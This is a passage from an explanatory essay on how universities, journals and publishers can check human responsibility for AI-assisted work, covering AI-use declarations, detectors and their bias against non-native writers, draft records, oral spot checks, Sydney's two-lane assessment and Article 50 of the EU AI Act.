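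Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. So adding AI to a human check usually improves it, but adding a person to a good AI check may make it worse. An organization that wants to keep the person for other reasons, such as having someone who can explain the decision, has to accept that the check may be less accurate.

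All of this supports using AI openly. If the journal knew that its reviewer had copied the chatbot, it could stop paying her, or find someone who would read the paper first and bring the missed errors back down to 12%. The journal loses that choice when the reviewer uses AI secretly, even if the AI is better than she is.

### What a process needs to know about its checkers

Human checking is *meaningful oversight* only if the checker has the time, knowledge and power to notice an error and change the outcome. An organization can fairly easily find out how many cases each checker handles and whether a checker's advice has ever led anyone to reverse a decision. It is much harder to find out what the checker did with each case.

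Checkers can add something to an AI's answer if they form an opinion before seeing it, but they tend to move toward the answer if they see it first. If a checker uses the same model as the person who did the work, both may also miss the same errors. A disclosure form with only the question "Did you use AI?" doesn't show whether the checker formed an opinion first or used the same model.

The organization also needs to know how many errors its checkers catch, and it can't learn this from how often they approve decisions. An official who approves 98 of 100 decisions could be careless or could be overseeing a very accurate system. If five of the 100 were wrong, the official missed at least three. But someone needs an independent way to know that five were wrong, such as planting the errors or reviewing a sample of the decisions without AI.

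Even good records can fail to show whether anyone checked the work. Under Judge Wingate's new rule, the printed cases attached to a draft prove that the cases exist, but not that anyone has read them.

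## Which measures keep a person answerable?

A judge who wants to know whether a clerk has read the printed cases can ask her about one of them. That takes a few minutes, but a lecturer with 300 essays would need 75 hours to question every student for 15 minutes each. Most universities and journals therefore start by asking people to declare their AI use on a form, which takes much less time.

### Declarations

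Declarations support the disclosure rule. *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence* (2026) shows that universities ask for very different amounts of detail in them. Some accept a general statement, while Hong Kong Metropolitan University has students list each tool and its purpose, and the University of Toronto asks for an appendix of prompts and outputs.

King's Business School in London put a mandatory declaration on its coursework coversheet. Chahna Gonsalves (2025), who teaches there, found that 74% of students did not complete it, according to *Structuring Transparency* (2026). Her interviews suggested that students were put off by fear of academic consequences, ambiguous guidelines, inconsistent enforcement and the influence of peers. Students said filling in the form felt like admitting to plagiarism.

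Accounts of the 74% differ. In *Disclosure or Disarray?*, Kohli describes it as a share of the students who had used AI. If it is a share of all students, it includes some who had nothing to declare. Either way, the school could learn little from a blank box. A student could leave it blank because she was hiding AI use, hadn't used any, or didn't understand the question. Gonsalves told Kohli that students have no compelling reason to be truthful and that universities have no real way to check.

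In one University of Cape Town course, every student submitted a completed declaration with their assignment, and only a handful seemed dishonest to the teacher. But the teacher could judge only from the declaration and the assignment, so a careful liar would have seemed honest.

Honest declarations may also leave out how AI shaped a person's thinking. In *Themes in the declared use of generative artificial intelligence* (Maguire, English and Cao, 2025), students could use AI on an assignment if they declared and explained it. Many described surface uses such as proofreading, and few explained how AI had shaped their reasoning. A more structured form might draw out more detail, and *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026) describes a project to design one for researchers on that premise. But several participants in its design sessions preferred to describe their AI use in abstract terms because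 they worried about how readers would react.

Some policies make it risky for students either to declare AI use or to refuse to. According to Illingworth's *What UK university AI policies actually do* (2026), the University of Liverpool warns that a student who refuses to declare may be trying to hide that the work isn't their own. But a student who does declare AI use may expect a lower mark. One languages student avoided AI partly for this reason, according to Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026), which draws on focus groups and a survey of 1,055 UK students. Wonkhe concludes that declarations penalize honest students and miss the heaviest users. The interviews support the first claim, but the second is a plausible guess, since nobody knows which students lied.

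Universities could promise not to penalize disclosure. Jeannie Paterson, a law professor at the University of Melbourne, argues in Kohli's article that a declaration should not be the sole basis for punishing a student, because that would give dishonest students an advantage. The evidence that such a promise would work is indirect. In *Examining EAP Students' AI Disclosure Intention*, Du and He (2026) surveyed 324 students in China and found that those who felt safe admitting AI use were more inclined to disclose it. But these students had received no such promise, and the survey measured only whether they intended to disclose.

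Markers would also have to keep the promise. Times Higher Education's *Academics ‘marking students down’ when they suspect AI use* describes lecturers who gave less credit for work they thought AI had helped with, then changed their minds when reminded that the guidelines allowed declared use. The London School of Economics' *AI Use in Assessment in Management Courses* reports no significant difference in grades between students who used AI and those who didn't in two courses. That is mildly reassuring, although the two groups may have differed in ability.

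A university could make its promise more credible by hiding declarations from markers until they have graded the work. To test this, it could randomly assign courses to use the usual form, a shorter one, or a shorter one hidden from markers. It would then compare the declarations with an indirect survey of AI use in each group, because a rise in declarations could just mean that more students had used AI.

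### Detection and penalties

Detection supports both the do-it-yourself rule and the disclosure rule by making it riskier to hide AI use. So far, the risk of being caught seems small in British universities. The Guardian's count of proven AI cheating was on course to reach about 7.5 cases per 1,000 students in 2024–25, according to AFP's *Thousands of UK students caught cheating using AI* (2025). In HEPI's survey from that academic year, 8% of undergraduates said they had at some point submitted unedited AI text. Some may have had permission, but 8% is more than ten times the share universities caught.

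The few students who are caught can face severe penalties. The student newspaper Roar News reported that King's College London, which has tens of thousands of students, investigated 32 of them over AI in 2024–25, disciplined 17 and expelled five. Expulsion would frighten most people, but a student who has never heard of anyone being caught may not think about it.

Universities also punish innocent students. The University of Hong Kong's *False Positives and Real Anxiety* summarizes interviews with 58 students and 12 teachers, in which some students said they were penalized for work they had written entirely themselves. One class banned the grammar checker Grammarly, while AI-generated essays went undetected in another. Times Higher Education's *Fear of being flagged by AI detectors drives stress among students* (2026) reports a YouGov poll for Studiosity, a company that sells student support,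 in which three-quarters of UK students who used AI felt stressed about being falsely accused.

Early detectors were especially unfair to people writing in a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven of them on 91 essays from an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of these essays, but almost none by American eighth-graders. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably.

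The best detectors have improved a great deal since then. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas, in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), found that one commercial detector almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or the reverse. But even when the average error rate is low, the rate can be much higher for some groups than for others. Suppose a university checks 10,000 human-written essays, 9,000 of them by native speakers. If the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of the native speakers' essays and 5.5% of the others, it falsely accuses 45 native speakers and 55 non-native speakers. The university could truthfully report an error rate of 1%, although non-native speakers wrote only a tenth of the essays and received more than half of the false accusations. It therefore needs to know the error rate for each group, measured on the kind of writing its students submit.

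Even an accurate detector isn't enough to decide a case. A university usually has to show that misconduct was more likely than not, and Counsel, a magazine for barristers, argues that opaque scores are hard to reconcile with that standard. A student can't question a score the way she could question a witness. Thomas Lancaster, who researches academic integrity at Imperial College London, told The Guardian that AI misuse is "very hard to prove" when a student knows how to edit the output. The newspaper also found dozens of TikTok videos advertising tools for writing essays or disguising AI text.

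As AI text gets closer to what students write, a university that relies on detection must either keep its standard of evidence and catch fewer students, or accept weaker evidence and accuse more innocent ones. It will mostly catch careless students, so others will learn from the penalties to edit more thoroughly. A marker who suspects AI but can't prove it may quietly lower the grade, which denies the student any chance to respond.

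### Records of the process

A student can defend herself more easily if she can show how she wrote her essay. Doyle Clayton's *AI and Academic Misconduct*, a law firm's advice to students, recommends keeping dated drafts, reading logs and a document's version history. Trinka sells software that keeps a more detailed record, and its *How to make AI disclosure policies actually work in the classroom* describes recording revisions, pauses and pasted text as the student writes.

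These records show that someone using the student's account typed certain words at certain times. They don't show where the words came from, since she could have retyped a chatbot's essay from her phone. An honest student who drafts by hand and types everything up in one evening can also leave a suspicious record. Records are most useful when they contain something harder to fake than typing, such as notes on a source that she later decided not to use. They can also help her explain her choices months later, which supports the responsibility rule.

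When a policy requires students to save their drafts, they write under observation. Illingworth examined the AI policies of 96 British institutions and read 19 closely. He judged that eight of the 19 were mainly about detection, although many used the language of learning. In his view, a student who saves drafts because a policy tells her to is building "a defence file". He argues that trust works better, citing research in which institutions with honor codes had lower rates of self-reported cheating. That comparison is suggestive, but such institutions may attract different students, who may also be less willing to admit cheating.

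Trinka concedes that recording raises privacy questions and says students should know in advance what the software collects, who can see it and how long it is kept. It would be less intrusive to let students keep their own records and hand them over only if somebody questions their work. But if most students kept records, a student without any would start to look guilty. The privacy problem is worse at work, because an employer could use a record of pauses and corrections to find the slowest employees.

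Provenance marks, another kind of record, are hidden signals that AI companies add to their models' output so that software can later recognize it. They identify how someone made the content, not who made it, as PPC Land explains in an article on the EU's new rules. A mark therefore can't show whether a person checked the text. A missing mark shows even less, because retyping or rewording a passage can remove it.

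### Asking people to explain their work

Oral examinations test whether people can explain and defend their work, not whether they wrote it. A student who had AI write her essay, then studied it until she could defend every step, might pass. She would have broken the do-it-yourself rule, but she could still account for her work in Bovens's sense. The policy analyst who couldn't say why her report recommended closing one bus depot rather than the other would fail.

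In Wonkhe's survey, 38% of students said they sometimes submitted work they couldn't fully explain without going back to their sources. AI use was not among the stronger predictors of this, and students in the focus groups remembered classmates doing the same before ChatGPT.

Students in the focus groups said expecting to explain their work changed how they used AI. When facing an exam, one biomedical science student has the AI explain the material, argues with it, and has it set quizzes. For coursework alone, the same student just wants help to "get the thing finished". A mathematics student with an exam ahead took care over her AI-assisted assignments, while a computing student at the same university, whose module had no exam, described working on "autopilot".

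Wonkhe makes this one of its main findings, but the evidence is a handful of conversations with student representatives. Mathematics and computing students may also differ in other ways. The ALEKS placement tests provide stronger evidence for supervision, since only unsupervised students sped up on problems they could paste into a chatbot. The tests don't show that an exam months away has a similar effect on homework.

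Spot checks could make oral questioning practical. If the lecturer with 300 essays questions a random fifth of the students, she needs 15 hours instead of 75. A student who submits eight such essays during her degree has an 83% chance of being questioned at least once (1 − 0.8^8). Because selection is random, being chosen doesn't imply suspicion. Future Campus' *AI forces assessment of process* describes other options, such as supervising students while they write part of a take-home essay, or having a tutor sign off a lab report during the class.

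Speaking under pressure is a separate skill, however. A mature student told Wonkhe that an interview-style assessment had distressed many classmates and hadn't reflected the student's own knowledge. Another student, who has social anxiety and depression, wanted presentations to count alongside a second kind of assessment. An architecture student welcomed a one-to-one conversation but found presentations nerve-racking. Teachers can reduce the unfairness by letting students bring their essay and by grading what they explain rather than how fluently they speak. Holding the conversation online is riskier because AI could feed the student answers. The University of Sydney's *TL;DR* lists online oral exams among the assessments at risk from AI.

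### Sydney's two lanes

The University of Sydney has reorganized its assessment around what it can supervise. In the first half of 2025, it made AI use the default for assessments other than exams and tests, although teachers could still forbid it. From the second half of the year, the University of Sydney (2024) announced, it would move to two kinds of assessment:

- *Secure* assessments take place in person and under supervision. The examiner may allow AI, restrict it or ban it.
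- *Open* assessments are unsupervised, and students may use any available and relevant tools.

Teachers at the University of Sydney aren't allowed to ban or restrict AI in open assessments, according to slides from the university. Sydney is therefore keeping the rule that students must do the work themselves only where it can enforce it by watching them. A history student might use AI freely on an essay in March and then have to analyze an unfamiliar document under supervision in June.

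*Why banning the banning of AI in assessment* argues against banning AI, on the ground that universities should change the structure of assessment instead of telling students how they may use AI. An unsupervised ban gives an advantage to students who ignore it. Removing the ban also lets students talk openly with teachers about how they use AI.

Sydney and Melbourne let students use AI if they disclose it, and treat failure to disclose as possible misconduct, according to Future Campus. Sydney has dropped a ban it couldn't enforce in open work, but kept a disclosure rule it can't enforce there either. Students may be more willing to follow the disclosure rule, because admitting permitted use should carry less risk, but those who fear their markers' judgment will still have a reason to keep quiet.

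Secure assessments also can't cover everything. They operate mainly at the level of a whole degree, according to the University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment*, so a student could hand over most of the work in a single course to AI without facing a supervised check on it. Nobody can write a dissertation in a three-hour exam. A university can question the student about it afterwards, but it can't be sure that she learned to sustain a 10,000-word argument by writing one herself.

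### Correcting beliefs about others

Universities could also try to change what students believe about each other. A trial in Australia comes close to testing this. *Gaps in Generative AI Adoption* (Incekara-Hafalir and Li, 2025) describes a plan to survey 200 students about their own AI use and ask them to guess how many of their peers use AI and what those peers think of it. A second group of 300 students would then take part in an experiment.

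The experiment, however, corrects students' beliefs about employers. Half of the students are told how much employers value AI skills, and the other half are told nothing. The researchers then compare the two groups' planned AI use, how much they would pay for an AI course, and whether they find "shadow use" of AI in their studies morally acceptable. Some answer the last question directly and others through a list experiment. Even a clear result wouldn't show what happens when students learn the truth about their peers. The trial's registry page, last updated in November 2025, lists no results.

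The list experiment will also be imprecise. Within each half, 75 students see the sensitive statement and 75 don't. If students' counts have a standard deviation of about one statement, the margin of error is about 32 percentage points for each half and about 45 for the difference between the halves. This part of the trial could therefore detect only a very large effect of the information on students' views.

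Accurate figures about peers can weaken a norm when many of them break it, as in the hypothetical course. Wesley Schultz and colleagues reported a similar effect with electricity use in *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007). They told households how their consumption compared with their neighbors'. Households that had used more than average cut back, but those that had used less began to use more. Adding a smiling face next to the figure to show approval prevented this increase.

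A university should therefore choose carefully which fact it publicizes. "Ninety-four percent of students use AI for assessed work" sounds like permission. The same HEPI survey found that five in six students don't consider it acceptable to submit unedited AI text. Publicizing that finding supports the do-it-yourself rule by correcting what students think their peers approve of, rather than what they think their peers do. The university also has to be honest, because if it advertises a low rate of AI use from a survey in which students lied, those who know what their friends do will stop believing it.

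### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

The law can set rules on disclosure and responsibility for published text. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required organizations to label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They don't need a label if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for it. The amendment that postponed Article 14 left this duty in place but gave AI companies until December 2, 2026 to add machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on the market.

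The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain what counts as review. They aren't binding, but they are fairly strict:

- The reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, which includes at least checking the facts.
- Spell-checking, automated review and quick approval don't count.
- The exemption lapses if AI makes a substantive change after the reviewer has signed off.
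- The public should be able to find out easily who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

An organization that breaks the rule faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). Article 50 doesn't cover most of the work we have discussed, because private correspondence, internal documents, a consultant's compliance advice to a client and ordinary student essays don't count as text published to inform the public. A published government report like Deloitte's probably would count if it appeared in the EU, and its publisher would struggle to claim the exemption if nobody had checked the references.

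For readers, the exemption gives up disclosure in return for responsibility. A newspaper reader doesn't learn whether AI wrote an article, but can find out who answers for it. This provides stronger accountability than a label, because the publisher may have to explain itself to a regulator and may be fined.

But readers can't see whether the review took place. Because admitting AI use can reduce trust, publishers have a reason to claim the exemption from labelling after a hurried look. The guidelines at least require the publisher to label an AI-written article if a second AI system reviews it and a person checks only the grammar. A regulator would still need evidence of what the editor did, such as corrections or notes on sources.

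The exchange seems reasonable for a report of a council meeting, where readers mainly want accurate facts and can complain about errors. It is less satisfying for an essay on whether the council made the right decision, because readers may care whether a person thought the question through, and an editor can't provide that by checking facts.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Rule it mainly protects | What it can establish | How it fails |
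|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Disclosure | What the person was willing to admit | Silence is often safer, and nobody can check |
| Detector and penalty | Do-it-yourself, disclosure | That AI probably wrote a passage | Editing hides AI use; innocent people face accusations |
| Process record | Do-it-yourself | When and how someone entered the text | People can retype AI text; recording is intrusive |
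| Provenance mark | Disclosure | That AI produced some content | Marks can disappear and don't identify the user |
| Supervised work | Do-it-yourself | What the person can do alone | Unsuitable for long projects |
| Oral questioning | Responsibility | Whether the person understands the work | Takes time and disadvantages anxious speakers |
| Correcting beliefs | Whichever rule people misjudge | Nothing about any individual | Backfires if the true rate of rule-breaking is high |
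| Named editor (Article 50) | Responsibility | Who answers for a publication | Readers can't see whether anyone reviewed it |

Combining measures helps when one covers another's weakness. A declaration is more useful if a teacher may later ask the student about it, because the student then has to defend what she wrote on the form. Adding a detector to a declaration helps less, since a student who edits well can get past both.

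### Which rule should institutions defend?

People who want to restore the do-it-yourself rule can point out that many students still obey it. In a survey of more than 6,000 students at UK universities, 67% of those who used AI in their studies said they wouldn't use it for an assessment if told not to (Times Higher Education, *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds*, 2026). A university that drops its ban removes one of these students' reasons for writing their own essays. Supporters of the rule also want more supervision. No5 (2026), a barristers' chambers, expresses surprise that universities have almost uniformly refused to return to in-person exams.

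Opponents of bans would let people use AI and judge the result. An opinion article on Colleges4us (2025) argues that teachers faced with a bad AI-written paper should focus on why the writing is bad, and should reject invented sources whether a person or a machine made them up. In *Proof or it didn't happen*, Webb-Davies, who advises on AI at the University of Oxford, objects that neither declarations nor detection produces proof. If so, a ban that depends on them mainly restrains people who would have been honest anyway. It also burdens some of them. One student told Wonkhe that they asked whether AI was allowed on an assignment, were sent back and forth to the same member of staff, and finally stayed up all night to do the work without it.

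The 67% figure can be used to argue for or against a ban. If AI users mean what they say, a ban may keep 67 out of 100 doing their own work. But it may also let some of the other 33 get better grades for less effort, and the 67 may not put up with that for long.

Holding someone responsible for the finished work can be enough for a legal brief, but not for a student essay, which can be correct even if the student learned nothing. A teacher who stops requiring students to write their own essays has to test their learning some other way, and most supporters of dropping the rule, including Sydney, accept this. The remaining disagreement is whether, for unsupervised work, a rule that teachers can't enforce does more good by guiding students willing to follow it than harm by rewarding those who break it.

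A university could help settle that by randomly assigning seminar groups in a large course to write the same take-home essays either under a ban on AI or with AI allowed, then giving all of them the same supervised exam. If the groups under the ban did better on average, the ban would be worth keeping even though some students had ignored it. The university should also compare students who started the course with similar grades, to see whether obeying the ban lowered their essay marks.
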